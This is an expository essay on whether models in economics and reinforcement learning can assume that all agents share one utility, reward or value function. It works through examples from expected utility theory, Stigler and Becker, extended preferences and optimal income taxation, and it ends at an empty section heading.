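# Shared Value Functions: Can a Model of Decision-Making Assume That Everyone Optimises the Same Utility?

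## Utility, reward and value functions, and what it means to share one

A shared value function is one mathematical description of what is good, or of how well things are going, that a model applies to all its decision-makers. Economists and artificial intelligence researchers both use shared value functions. A macroeconomist studying how households respond to a tax cut may assume that millions of them have the same utility function, and an engineer training ten robots to clear a warehouse may give all ten the same reward. Companies that train language models often fit one reward function to the judgements of many people. One function is far easier to estimate and compute with than a million, and some modellers also think the assumption that people share one is roughly accurate.

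Whether it is realistic to assume that everyone optimises the same utility depends on what the agents share. Two people with the same utility function can still fight over food, and two robots with the same reward function can put different values on the same situation. Neither case is paradoxical once the terms are clear. Utility comes from economics and decision theory, while reward and value, in the technical sense, come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical feedback.

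### What a utility number means

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes a person prefers. Bentham and the other classical utilitarians took the numbers to measure pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists now take them to measure preference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Preferences need not be selfish. Someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on dinners has a higher utility for giving.

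Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" argued that people's choices were the only secure foundation for talk of utility, a challenge that opens a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. If somebody picks tea over coffee, we learn that tea ranks higher, but not by how much. On this view utility is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness works the same way. Topaz scores 8 and talc scores 1 because topaz scratches talc, and any other pair of numbers in that order would do as well.

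Order is not enough once chance comes in. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with the choice of whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and being dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain, and leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so one should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are ranked the same way, but taking the umbrella gives 4 and leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so one should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on the gaps between the utilities as well as their order. Utility with meaningful gaps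 is called cardinal.

A utility function is cardinal only in a limited way. If we multiply every utility by a positive number a and then add any number b, every expected utility changes from EU to a × EU + b, so the ranking of acts stays the same. Representation theorems show that if a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy certain axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the person does. The function is unique "up to positive affine transformation", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, which means that its scale and zero point are arbitrary. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ only in scale and zero point.

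Saying that two people have the same utility function can mean that they rank the same gambles in the same order, but not that they get the same amount out of an outcome, because preferences alone don't determine how to convert one person's units of utility into another's. If Alice and Bob both assign an outcome a utility of 10, it doesn't follow that they benefit from it equally.

### A standard formula for attitudes to risk

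Economists who need a utility function for money or consumption very often take one from the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) family. A note from the University of Oslo's *CRRA-utility* (2013) gives the formula:

u(c) = c^(1−θ) / (1−θ) for θ > 0 and θ ≠ 1, and u(c) = ln c for θ = 1

Here c is consumption, and the only parameter, θ, sets the attitude to proportional risks. Marginal utility, the gain from a little more consumption, is c^(−θ). With θ = 2, a person who consumes twice as much as a neighbour gains a quarter as much utility from the next pound, if we are willing to compare utility between people.

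The name comes from a standard measure of risk aversion, −c × u″(c) / u′(c), which for this family equals θ at every level of consumption. An even chance of consuming 100 or 400 gives an average of 250, and a person with θ = 0, who is neutral towards risk, would accept no less than 250 for certain instead. The smallest acceptable sure amount falls to 225 with θ = ½, 200 with θ = 1 and 160 with θ = 2. If both prizes are multiplied by ten, all of these amounts also grow tenfold. Risk aversion is "relative" here because it concerns risks as proportions of consumption, and "constant" because it is the same at every level of consumption.

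*Utility Theory* (Rao, 2020), a set of lecture slides, subtracts 1 from the numerator of the same formula. The subtraction makes the expression approach ln c as θ approaches 1. It also shifts every utility by a constant, so no one could tell from a person's choices between gambles which version that person "has".

Square-root utility is the member of this family with θ = ½, and it is the easiest to calculate with. The formula then gives 2√c, where the factor of 2 only changes the scale.

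### Rewards, returns and the Bellman equation

Utility attaches to outcomes, but many decisions deliver their results in instalments. Reinforcement learning deals with decisions of this kind. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, a single number that the reward function fixes for that state and action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, each multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step of delay:

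G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Economists usually write β for the discount factor and often use γ for the risk parameter, which makes it easy for readers from one field to misread the other's papers. With a discount factor of γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. A low discount factor may therefore represent either impatience or a high risk that the interaction will end soon.

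The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Murphy notes that choosing a policy to maximise the expected sum of rewards is a case of maximising expected utility. The utility in this case is the return. A single reward corresponds to something smaller, such as the utility of one day's consumption.

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard reinforcement learning textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, the calculation of rewards lies outside the agent because it defines the agent's task. An engineer who gives ten robots the same reward function is therefore making a design decision, which may be unwise but can hardly be false, whereas an economist who gives ten households the same utility function is making a guess about those households and may be wrong.

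The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, breaks a long sum of rewards into one step and a remainder. For an agent that acts as well as possible,

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The value of a state is the reward for the best action there plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states s′. For an agent with any fixed policy, the value is an average over the actions the policy selects instead of a maximum over actions.

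Suppose a fruit picker can sell a whole crate today for a reward of 4, or sell a few pieces today for 1 and the rest tomorrow for 5. Let γ be 0.9. We work backwards from tomorrow. If the picker still has the rest of the crate then, only the reward of 5 remains, so V(tomorrow) = 5. Today, selling everything gives 4, and splitting the sale gives 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The value is the larger of the two, so V(today) = 5.5 and the best action is to split the sale.

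Rewards cannot be changed as freely as utilities without affecting decisions. Multiplying every reward by a positive number does not change which choice is best. Nor does adding a constant c to every reward in a task that never ends, because this raises the value of every state by c / (1 − γ). In a task that ends, however, adding a constant may change the best choice. Suppose the picker's discount factor is 0.5, so that selling today (4) beats waiting (1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5). If 3 is added to every reward, waiting (4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8) beats selling today (7), because the picker who waits receives the extra 3 twice. It is therefore riskier to say that two agents share a reward function "up to a constant" than to say the same of a utility function.

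### Four things that people might share

The claim that everyone has the same value function can mean that all agents receive the same reward, a single number computed from what happens to the whole group. Then R₁ = R₂ = … for every state and combination of actions. This is the usual set-up for teams of learning agents.

Or it can mean that people have identical own-payoff utility. Everyone has the same formula u but applies it to their own situation, so Ada's utility is u(Ada's consumption) and Ben's is u(Ben's consumption). Economists make this claim when they give all households the same CRRA function with the same θ.

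A representative-agent model uses a single hypothetical decision-maker whose choices or preferences stand for those of a population. The model describes the population in aggregate, so individual members need not resemble the agent or one another. Aggregation theorems give the conditions under which this substitution works.

Lastly, "the same value function" may refer to software. Under parameter sharing, several learning agents use one neural network with one set of weights, and that network may estimate all of their values. The agents may have the same goals or different ones, because parameter sharing concerns how the estimates are computed.

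Dividing a cake between Ada and Ben shows how much these claims differ. Ada gets a fraction x and Ben gets the remaining 1 − x. Each has square-root utility for their own slice. Under a common reward, each instead receives the sum √x + √(1 − x). The representative agent is a single person with square-root utility who eats the whole cake.

| Ada's slice | Ada's own-payoff utility | Ben's own-payoff utility | Common reward | Representative agent's utility |
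|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.37 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 1 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

If Ada and Ben have the same utility function over their own payoffs, they rank the possible divisions of the cake in opposite orders, because every change in the division helps one and hurts the other. They do value their own cake in the same way. Both would rather have half for certain (utility 0.71) than toss a coin for the whole (expected utility 0.5), and both would trade the coin toss for any guaranteed slice larger than a quarter. This similarity may help them agree on a division, but their interests still conflict.

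The common reward does remove the conflict. Both of them now want an equal split, and if Ada has 0.64 she will give some back. They agree only because they share this reward, and a shared reward need not be fair. If the reward were √x for both of them, Ben would want to give Ada the whole cake. A common reward also doesn't guarantee success. Suppose each must reach for the left or right half without consulting the other, and the cake falls on the floor if they reach for the same half. They can then both end up with no cake even though they have the same goal.

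The sum in the table also depends on how one person's utility compares with another's, which their preferences do not determine. Doubling Ada's utility function changes none of her choices about her own slice, since the scale is arbitrary. But the split that maximises the new sum, 2√x + √(1 − x), gives her 80 per cent of the cake. Anyone who builds a common reward out of individual utilities has to decide, knowingly or not, how much each person's units count.

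The representative agent has a utility of 1 at every division, so it is indifferent to how the cake is divided, which is all Ada and Ben are arguing about. It works very well for some other questions. Suppose they have divided the cake and each makes a slice last over many days, with square-root utility for each day's portion. QuantEcon's open lecture *Optimal Savings I* solves this problem for a single eater with CRRA utility and finds that the best plan is to eat a fraction 1 − γ^(1/θ) of what remains each day. With γ = 0.9 and θ = ½, that is 1 − 0.81, or 19 per cent. If Ada and Ben each eat 19 per cent of their own remaining slice, together they eat 19 per cent of the remaining cake, however they divided it. A model with a single eater therefore predicts their total consumption exactly, but not how much each of them eats.

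A shared network is compatible with any of this. A network trained to estimate a person's utility from the size of their own slice will return 0.8 for Ada's 0.64 and 0.6 for Ben's 0.36, using one set of weights for two opposed interests. In the same way, a program that learns chess by playing against itself can use one network for both sides. If the network is instead given only the division of the cake, and not whose utility to estimate, it has to return one number for both people. When Ada's and Ben's utilities appear equally often in the training data and the training penalises squared errors, the best it can do is their average, 0.7, which is half the common reward and matches neither person's utility. A programmer who omits that input just to save on weights therefore unintentionally replaces two people's separate interests with a group objective.

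### Why different choices do not prove different utility

Choices depend on a good deal besides utility, so people with identical own-payoff utility may still buy different things in the same shop. Such differences make identical own-payoff utility look like the easiest of the four claims to refute, but they don't refute it on their own.

Differences in wealth are the oldest example of why people with the same utility function can make different choices. In Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 version, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lottery ticket pays either 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal chances. A rich man can reasonably buy it for 9,000 ducats, but a pauper would be foolish to. This can be true even if both have square-root utility for total wealth, because they start at different points on the function. Someone whose whole fortune is 9,000 ducats has a utility of about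 94.9 without the ticket and an expected utility of about 70.7 with it, so they should refuse. Someone with a million ducats has a utility of 1,000 without the ticket and an expected utility of just under 1,000.5 with it, so they should buy.

People with the same utility function can also act differently because their beliefs differ. In the earlier umbrella example, taking the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry without it 10. A person who puts the chance of rain at 0.6 takes the umbrella. A person with the same utilities who puts the chance at 0.4 leaves it at home, because leaving it has an expected utility of 6. Information can produce this difference in belief, since both may have started at 0.6 and only the second looked at the forecast. Options matter too. A third person with the same utility function gets wet because they don't own an umbrella.

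Matching choices don't prove matching utilities either. Someone with the second set of umbrella utilities (4, 2 and 8) who puts the chance of rain at 0.7 will take the umbrella, because taking it gives 4 and leaving it gives an expected 3.8. An observer who sees only the choice can't distinguish this person from the one with different utilities who thinks rain is less likely.

To show that people have heterogeneous preferences, meaning preferences that differ even when circumstances and information are the same, an observer has to measure circumstances and information or hold them fixed. This standard is hard to meet, which leaves room for the claim that all tastes are alike but doesn't support it. The umbrella carriers might have the same utilities and different beliefs, or the reverse, and we can't tell which just from seeing them carry umbrellas.

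### The same reward, but different values

A value function is different from a reward function, though some people use the first term when they mean the second. In the fruit picker example, changing the policy, discount factor or environment can change the value of today even if the rewards for selling good fruit stay the same. With γ = 0.9, that value is 5.5 for a picker who acts optimally, but 4 for one whose policy is always to sell at once. It is also 4 for a picker with γ = 0.5 who acts optimally, because selling at once is then the best choice. If the fruit has a 50% chance of spoiling overnight and being worth nothing, waiting gives the picker with γ = 0.9 only 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 5 = 3.25, so selling at once is optimal and the value is again 4.

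The policy an agent follows can have a large effect on the value of a state. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes a small grid world in which an agent moves one square at a time and loses 1 whenever it bumps into the edge. Any move from one special square earns 10 and sends the agent to another square on the grid. With γ = 0.9, the special square has a value of 8.8 for an agent that moves at random and 24.4 for an agent with the best policy. The value for the random agent is below the immediate reward of 10 because that agent is likely to bump into an edge afterwards.

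The cake-eating problem shows how the discount factor affects people who act optimally. QuantEcon's solution puts the value of a cake of size x at (1 − γ^(1/θ))^(−θ) × u(x), where γ is the discount factor. With square-root utility (θ = 0.5) and γ = 0.9, that is about 2.3 times the utility of eating everything at once. With γ = 0.5 it is about 1.15 times, and the less patient eater eats three quarters of the cake on the first day. Both eaters have the same utility function if that means only the utility of a day's portion, but that function alone doesn't determine how fast either will eat.

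Conversely, agents with different rewards can behave identically. Murphy describes reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards to guide learning. If the extra reward for a move from state s to state s′ has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state, the additions cancel along the way and the best policy does not change. In the picker's case, suppose Φ is 2 for tomorrow and 0 for today and for the end. With γ = 0.9, waiting then earns 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 today and 5 − 2 = 3 tomorrow, for a return of 2.8 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.5, the same as before. The rewards and the value of tomorrow have changed, but the picker still waits.

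When several agents act at once, each agent's value also depends on what the others do. Agents Lab's *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* objects that papers often state the goal as each agent maximising its own expected return but leave out the other agents' policies, which are needed to tell whether a given policy achieves the goal. To work out Ada's expected return from her reward function, we also need to know how Ben will behave.

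A common reward comes closest to guaranteeing a common value function. If all agents receive the same reward at every step and have the same discount factor, they have the same expected return from any given state when everyone's policies are held fixed. Their own expectations will match only if they also have the same information. Two robots that lift a crate for a common reward will expect different returns if only one can see that the handle is cracked.

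## The argument that tastes are the same and only circumstances differ

People with the same utility function can make different choices because their wealth, beliefs or options differ. The Chicago economists George Stigler and Gary Becker wanted to explain as much behaviour as possible this way. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), they proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". The title is a Latin proverb, "there is no disputing about tastes", which is usually taken to mean that argument is pointless once two people want different things. Stigler and Becker instead compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about because they are there, will be there next year and are the same for everyone.

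In the terms used so far, they were arguing for identical own-payoff utility.

### Stigler and Becker's premises

Stigler and Becker begin their argument with method. An economist who traces a difference in behaviour to tastes stops there and leaves the rest to psychologists or anthropologists, while one who assumes that tastes are alike has to keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes. Stigler and Becker thought we should choose whichever approach explains more.

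The obvious difficulty is that two people with the same income, in the same shop, fill their baskets differently. To deal with it they used a theory of household production that Becker had helped to develop. On this theory people don't want most goods for their own sake. They combine goods with time and skill to produce the things they do want, which Stigler and Becker call commodities. The utility function is U(Z₁, Z₂, …), where each Z is the amount of one commodity, and each commodity has a production function:

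Z = f(goods, time, skills, other inputs)

A commodity has no market price, but it has a shadow price, which is the cost to a particular household of producing a little more of it. That cost depends on the household's wages, education and experience, so two people who face the same market prices can face quite different shadow prices for what they really want.

The last premise is that explanations based on prices and incomes are more constrained than explanations based on tastes. Economic theory limits how people can respond to a price, and in particular they should generally buy less when it rises. Tastes have what Stigler and Becker call "endless degrees of freedom", so an economist can always invent a taste that fits the behaviour.

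None of this shows that tastes are alike, and they admitted that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof". They instead offered successful explanations of four things that people usually attribute to changing tastes: addiction, habit, advertising and fashion. In a footnote, they pointed out that consistently assuming stable preferences rules out any preference for enjoying things sooner, which would give everybody a discount factor of 1.

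### Music and heroin

The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music people hear, the more they are likely to want. Stigler and Becker argue that the listener's tastes stay the same, but that hearing music builds up a stock of skill, or "music capital", which makes each hour of listening more productive.

Suppose an hour of listening gives a beginner one unit of music appreciation and gives an experienced listener four, and that either could earn £20 in the hour. A unit of appreciation then costs the beginner £20 and the experienced listener £5. The experienced listener consumes more of it because it is cheaper, although both have the same utility function. (These prices are slightly too high. Listening today also builds skill for later, and Stigler and Becker subtract the value of that investment from the cost.)

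People spend more time on music as they get to know it only if their demand for appreciation responds strongly to its price. If the price falls to a quarter and consumption rises sixteenfold, an elasticity of 2, the experienced listener spends four times as long listening. If consumption only doubles, an elasticity of ½, the listening time halves.

Heroin works the other way, because past use reduces the euphoria that a dose produces. Suppose the yield of a dose falls from four units of euphoria to one, so that the price of a unit quadruples. If the elasticity of demand for euphoria is ½, the user gets half as much euphoria but takes twice as many doses, with no change in taste. Stigler and Becker argue that demand that is insensitive to price causes addiction, which reverses the common claim that addiction makes demand insensitive to price.

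Their account has testable consequences. A tax on a harmfully addictive good should mostly take money from addicts without reducing their use much, whereas a tax on a beneficially addictive good should reduce its use substantially. They use the same idea to explain why the old change their habits less than the young when a country develops. Older people have fewer years left to benefit from new skills, so they have less reason to acquire them even if they want the same things as the young.

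The argument is weakest in its reliance on music capital, which nobody can observe. If we infer a person's capital from how much they listen, then using it to explain their listening is circular. Before the *American Economic Review* published the paper, its editor complained to Stigler and Becker that the sections on addiction, habits and fads did not seem to generate refutable hypotheses. That was a little harsh, given the prediction about taxes, but that prediction concerns how users respond to a price, not why they started taking heroin. An article in the Mises Institute's online publication, Mises Daily, asks why heroin users with the same tastes as music lovers don't switch to music, where the returns increase. It objects that Stigler and Becker have merely moved the differences between people out of tastes and into other variables. Stigler and Becker had no answer, and wrote that they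 would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

### One function with room for everybody

The general method behind such claims is to write each person's utility as U(x, θ), where x is the outcome and θ is a list of the person's characteristics. Everyone has the same function U, and people differ only in θ. In the CRRA formula, θ was a single characteristic, the person's attitude to risk.

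We can always write a single utility function U(x, θ) that everyone shares. If we number the people in the world and let θ be a person's number, we can define U(x, 1) as the first person's utility function, U(x, 2) as the second's, and so on. This works even if people agree about nothing, so being able to write such a function is no evidence that tastes are alike.

The device becomes informative when θ is something we can observe. The philosopher John Broome has a simple example. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, imagines someone whose preferences between comfort and excitement depend on age, t:

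U = (t/100) × ln(comfort) + (1 − t/100) × ln(excitement)

If comfort and excitement were for sale, a person with this utility function would spend t per cent of their budget on comfort at age t, so 30 per cent at 30 and 70 per cent at 70. This prediction could easily be false, since two 40-year-olds who divided their budgets differently would refute it.

If we replace t/100 with an unobserved weight θ, which can be any number between 0 and 1, every way of dividing the budget between the two is the best choice for some θ, so no single purchase could count against the theory. Restricting θ makes the theory testable again. If a person's θ has to stay the same, someone who spends 30 per cent on comfort in March must spend 30 per cent in April, even if prices change. If θ can take only two values in the whole population, we should see only two ways of dividing a budget.

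Stigler and Becker's thesis has content as long as θ consists of measured quantities such as wages, schooling and years of practice, but not if θ also includes whatever is needed to explain the remaining differences.

Even if age fully determined how everyone weighs comfort against excitement, the 30-year-old would still prefer a life with 40 units of comfort and 60 of excitement, and the 70-year-old would still prefer the reverse. We can correctly say either that they have the same utility function, with age as an input, or that they have different preferences. The choice hardly matters for predicting what they buy, but it matters a great deal if someone wants to use the shared function to decide which of them is better off.

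### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Most policies help some people at the expense of others, so a common scale for everyone's gains and losses would be convenient. People's choices alone don't provide one, because the scale of each person's utility function is arbitrary.

Lionel Robbins, an economist at the London School of Economics, made this problem famous in the 1930s. He held that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction is a value judgement, which economics cannot demonstrate. That doesn't mean governments should avoid making it. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment first published in 1938, Robbins (1997) called the practical implications of his dispute with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender". An article in Mises Wire uses the same comment to argue that Robbins never dismissed comparisons of utility between people as meaningless, although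 some of his admirers think he did.

Other economists tried to manage without comparing different people's well-being. One popular test asks whether the people who gain from a policy could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead, even if they never do. A policy that gives a millionaire £110 and costs a cleaner £100 passes. The philosophers Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, object that this test still makes a comparison, and a very implausible one, because it treats an extra pound as worth the same to everybody however rich they are.

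### Preferences about being someone else

The economist John Harsanyi thought that preferences could supply the missing scale if we considered enough of them. People have views about whose life they would rather live, and most of us would rather be Queen Victoria than a Roman slave. Greaves and Lederman give the example of Makena, who prefers meat to fish, and Laurence, who prefers fish to meat. Makena may also have a preference between eating meat as herself, with her own tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with his. Philosophers call this an extended preference. If everybody had the same extended preferences, we could say that Makena eating meat is better off than Laurence eating fish whenever everybody would rather be Makena.

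Harsanyi believed that everybody has fundamentally the same tastes, and the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm argued similarly. Preferences have causes, such as genes and upbringing. A complete list of these causes, φ, would determine what a person prefers, so a single function U(x; φ) describes everyone's preferences. We can then add the causes to the description of the lives we are comparing. For example, we can ask people whether they would like a life of adventure together with a taste for adventure and the kind of childhood that produces one, rather than just a life of adventure. Kolm's advice was to put whatever makes two people differ "within the object of the preferences". He thought that once we have done this for everything, no difference between them can remain.

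Broome objects that something can cause a preference without being its object. In his formula for comfort and excitement, age affects how a person weighs the two goods, but the formula contains no information about whether anyone wants to be older. It gives a life with 20 units of comfort and 5 of excitement a utility of 1.89 at age 20 and 2.30 at age 50, as if being 50 were better. Multiplying the formula by 100/t leaves the ranking of lives at any given age unchanged, but the same life then scores 9.43 at 20 and 4.61 at 50, as if being 20 were better. Both versions fit every choice that anyone makes between comfort and excitement, so neither shows which age is preferable. The universal function U(x; φ) has the same limitation, because it contains a separate ranking of lives for each value of φ and provides no way to merge them into one.

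Broome, for example, would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, even on academic pay. He knows he would care less about knowledge as a financial adviser, but he cares about it now and can't set that aside when he compares the two lives. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. They would still disagree if each life were described more fully, including its values and their causes.

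Broome finds a second argument for agreement in Harsanyi. If I took on all of Laurence's characteristics, nothing of my own personality would be left, so that life would be exactly as good for me as it is for Laurence, and the same is true for anyone else. Broome accepts this but denies that all rational and well-informed people must therefore prefer the same lives. Two such people may weigh knowledge against money differently without either being mistaken, because there may be no fact about whether a life with more knowledge is better than one with more money. He has no doubt that we can compare people's well-being, but he thinks the comparison has to rest on something other than preferences. Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, takes this to refute ordinalism, which he defines as the view that only preferences can inform us about well-being.

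### What Greaves and Lederman rescue

Greaves and Lederman agree with Broome that people's extended preferences differ, but they defend the idea that we have such preferences. Some philosophers had found the idea incoherent. Their objection is that one person could not possibly be another, so it is unclear what Makena would be preferring if she preferred to be Laurence.

Their answer borrows from a well-known puzzle about belief. The philosopher John Perry described knowing that someone in a supermarket was spilling sugar, without realising that it was him. When he found out, he learned something about his own place in the world, beyond the fact that a certain shopper had a leaking bag. We can represent beliefs like this with pairs of a possible world and a person in it. Makena's extended preferences rank the same kind of pairs. She can rank them without thinking that she might turn out to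 be Laurence, just as a sick person can prefer to recover without expecting to.

The trouble starts when we try to build a scale of well-being out of these preferences. Take two people, Olga and Neil, and two policies, A and B. Each of them prefers A for himself or herself. But everybody, including the two of them, would rather be Olga under B than Neil under A, and would rather be Neil under B than Olga under A. If we respect people's preferences about their own lives, and also respect preferences that everyone shares, we have to say that

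Olga under A is better off than Olga under B, who is better off than Neil under A, who is better off than Neil under B, who is better off than Olga under A.

This goes in a circle only because Olga rejects Neil's view of which policy is better for him, and Neil rejects Olga's view of which is better for her. We could prevent it by requiring rational people to accept each person's preferences about that person's own life.

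Greaves and Lederman find no good way to justify the requirement. If rationality means only consistency and accurate information, the requirement is false, because an academic may think so little of bankers' values that she would want them frustrated if she had to hold them herself. If rationality instead means never contradicting the facts about who is better off, then whenever two rational people disagree about a pair of lives, neither life is better and the two are not equally good. In a country of any size, somebody will disagree about nearly every pair, so we could compare almost nobody. The remaining option is to require rational preferences to match the facts about well-being exactly. Everyone then agrees, but the theory is circular, because it explains better lives by what rational people prefer and rational people by their preferring better lives.

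Greaves and Lederman suggest two other options for anyone who wants to base well-being on preferences. One is to compare how high an outcome stands in each person's own ranking. The other is to treat the strength of a desire as a basic fact that can be compared between people, as we seem to do when we say that one child wants the ice cream more than another does. In a companion paper, they ask how to combine extended preferences that differ. They recommend rules under which the ranking of two lives can depend on how people rank other lives, which violates one of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem.

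### Equal shares for unknown utilities

The economist Abba Lerner found a use for a shared utility function even when people differ. In *The Economics of Control* (1944), he asked how to divide a fixed income between people when nobody knows who gets more satisfaction from it. Meade (1945), in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, describes Lerner's "interesting and elegant proof" that an equal division gives the greatest probable total satisfaction, provided that each person's marginal utility falls as income rises.

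If Ada's utility from the cake she and Ben were dividing is 2√x and Ben's is √x, their total utility is greatest when Ada gets 80 per cent. Now suppose we know that one of them has the doubled function but have no idea which.

| Division | Total if Ada has the doubled function | Total if Ben has it | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada 80%, Ben 20% | 2.24 | 1.79 | 2.01 |
| Ada 50%, Ben 50% | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 |

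Giving Ada 80 per cent yields 0.12 more than an equal division if we have guessed right and 0.33 less if we have guessed wrong, so if the two are equally likely, an equal division is better on average.

The reasoning extends to other utility functions. A planner who can't tell the two apart has to use the same expected utility function for both, which here is 1.5√x. Because this function has diminishing marginal utility, moving a little cake from the person with more to the person with less always raises the expected total. So Ada and Ben share a utility function in the planner's calculation even though they don't in real life. In this argument, the common function describes the planner's ignorance. Evidence that people differ does not undermine it unless it also shows who differs in which direction.

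Lerner's conclusion depends on the ignorance being symmetrical. If there is a 70 per cent chance that Ada has the doubled function, the best division gives her about 63 per cent of the cake. *Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism* (2007) identifies the assumption that every assignment of utility functions to people is equally likely as the most controversial part of the theorem. The calculation also adds Ada's utility to Ben's, so it assumes that a common unit exists and that we just don't know how much each of them gets. Anyone who thought the comparison meaningless would not have accepted this. The cake also has a fixed size, whereas people's incomes depend on how hard they work, which depends on how much of their pay they can keep.

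### Identical tastes and the income tax

The Scottish economist James Mirrlees built that last complication into a model that still shapes the theory of taxation. In *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation* (1971), he gives everyone the same utility function of consumption and working time. People differ only in ability, the amount they produce in an hour. The government would like to tax ability but can see only income, and if it taxes income too heavily, able people work less.

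Mirrlees set aside differences in taste at the start, remarking that "it is natural to assume them away". In 1928 the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou had already made the assumption, "for want of a better", that all taxpayers have the same temperament. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2018) still describe identical preferences as part of the classical framework.

In the model, assuming that everyone has the same tastes lets the government add up utilities measured in the same units. It also lets the government treat income as evidence of ability, since nothing else could make one person earn more than another. The effects of the assumption are easiest to see when the government can observe ability directly. With the logarithmic utility function from Mirrlees's numerical examples, and the simple sum of utilities as the goal, the best plan gives everyone the same consumption and makes abler people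 work longer. In one example, everyone consumes 0.19. Someone who could produce 0.38 in a full day works half of it, and someone who could produce 0.76 works three quarters. The abler person is worse off because they work longer and consume no more.

This plan fails when the government can see only income, because able people would pretend to be less able. Mirrlees had expected his analysis to support high taxes, and he admitted that it didn't. In his five examples with a realistic spread of ability, the tax on an extra pound of income ranged from 15 to 39 per cent. In a sixth, with a much wider spread, it ranged from 49 to 60 per cent. How much to redistribute therefore depends heavily on how much income inequality comes from differences in ability, and Mirrlees had assumed that all of it does.

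Taxes on goods raise a similar problem. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that a government with a well-designed income tax may have no reason to tax some goods more heavily than others. Kaplow, in *Optimal Policy with Heterogeneous Preferences*, asks whether this and other standard results hold when people's preferences differ. Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, show that Atkinson and Stiglitz's result can still hold, but only if the differences in taste satisfy certain conditions.

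### When some people just want more money

Lockwood and Weinzierl (2015), in *De Gustibus non est Taxandum*, put differences in taste back into the income tax model. In their version a person's utility is

U = consumption − (income / (w × θ))^(1 + 1/ε)

where w is ability, θ is how much the person cares about consumption relative to leisure, and ε measures how strongly work responds to pay. Ability and taste appear only as the product w × θ. Someone with an ability of 30 and a taste of 1 will therefore earn exactly as much, under any income tax, as someone with an ability of 15 and a taste of 2. The tax authority can't distinguish a gifted person who works moderately from a less gifted one who works long hours for the money.

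If society regards a weak desire for money as a misfortune like low ability, the distinction between them doesn't matter and Mirrlees's answer still holds. Many people don't see it that way. Lockwood and Weinzierl quote Milton Friedman, who argued that if people are alike in ability and resources but some prefer leisure and others goods, equal treatment requires unequal pay. They therefore assume that the government wants to compensate people for low ability but not for their tastes.

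Differences in taste can either weaken or strengthen the case for redistribution. Lockwood and Weinzierl prove, for the utility function above and a standard way of weighting people by ability, that these differences weaken the case if people with higher incomes tend to care more about consumption. The best tax then has lower marginal rates at every income and a smaller payment to people who earn nothing. But if high earners tend to care less about consumption, they must be even more able than their incomes suggest, and the government should redistribute more.

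The size of the effect depends on a statistic they call β, which is unrelated to discounting and is roughly the share of the variation in income that comes from tastes. They calculated the best tax for an economy resembling the United States in 2011. Raising β from 0 to 0.25 lowered the marginal tax rate by 5.6 percentage points at an income of $50,000 and by 2.5 points at $500,000. People at the tenth percentile of income received $27,536 a year, $2,181 less than when β was 0. If β were 1, so that all the variation came from tastes, the best tax would be zero.

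Nobody can estimate β from tax records alone, because incomes show only the product of ability and taste. Lockwood and Weinzierl used the World Values Survey, which asked people how closely they resembled someone who thinks it important to be rich and have expensive things. They estimated β for 13 rich countries from the relationship between the answers and reported income. Countries with a higher β redistributed somewhat less, but the slope was −2.19 with a standard error of 1.27, so the relationship could well be due to chance in such a small sample. They also note that less redistribution may instead cause people's tastes to diverge more.

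## How much people's preferences differ when they are measured

Lockwood and Weinzierl had to infer differences in taste from a survey question about wanting to be rich. Other researchers measure preferences more directly, by giving everybody the same choices. Everyone then has the same options and, if the instructions are clear, the same information, but their wealth can still differ.

### From choices to preferences

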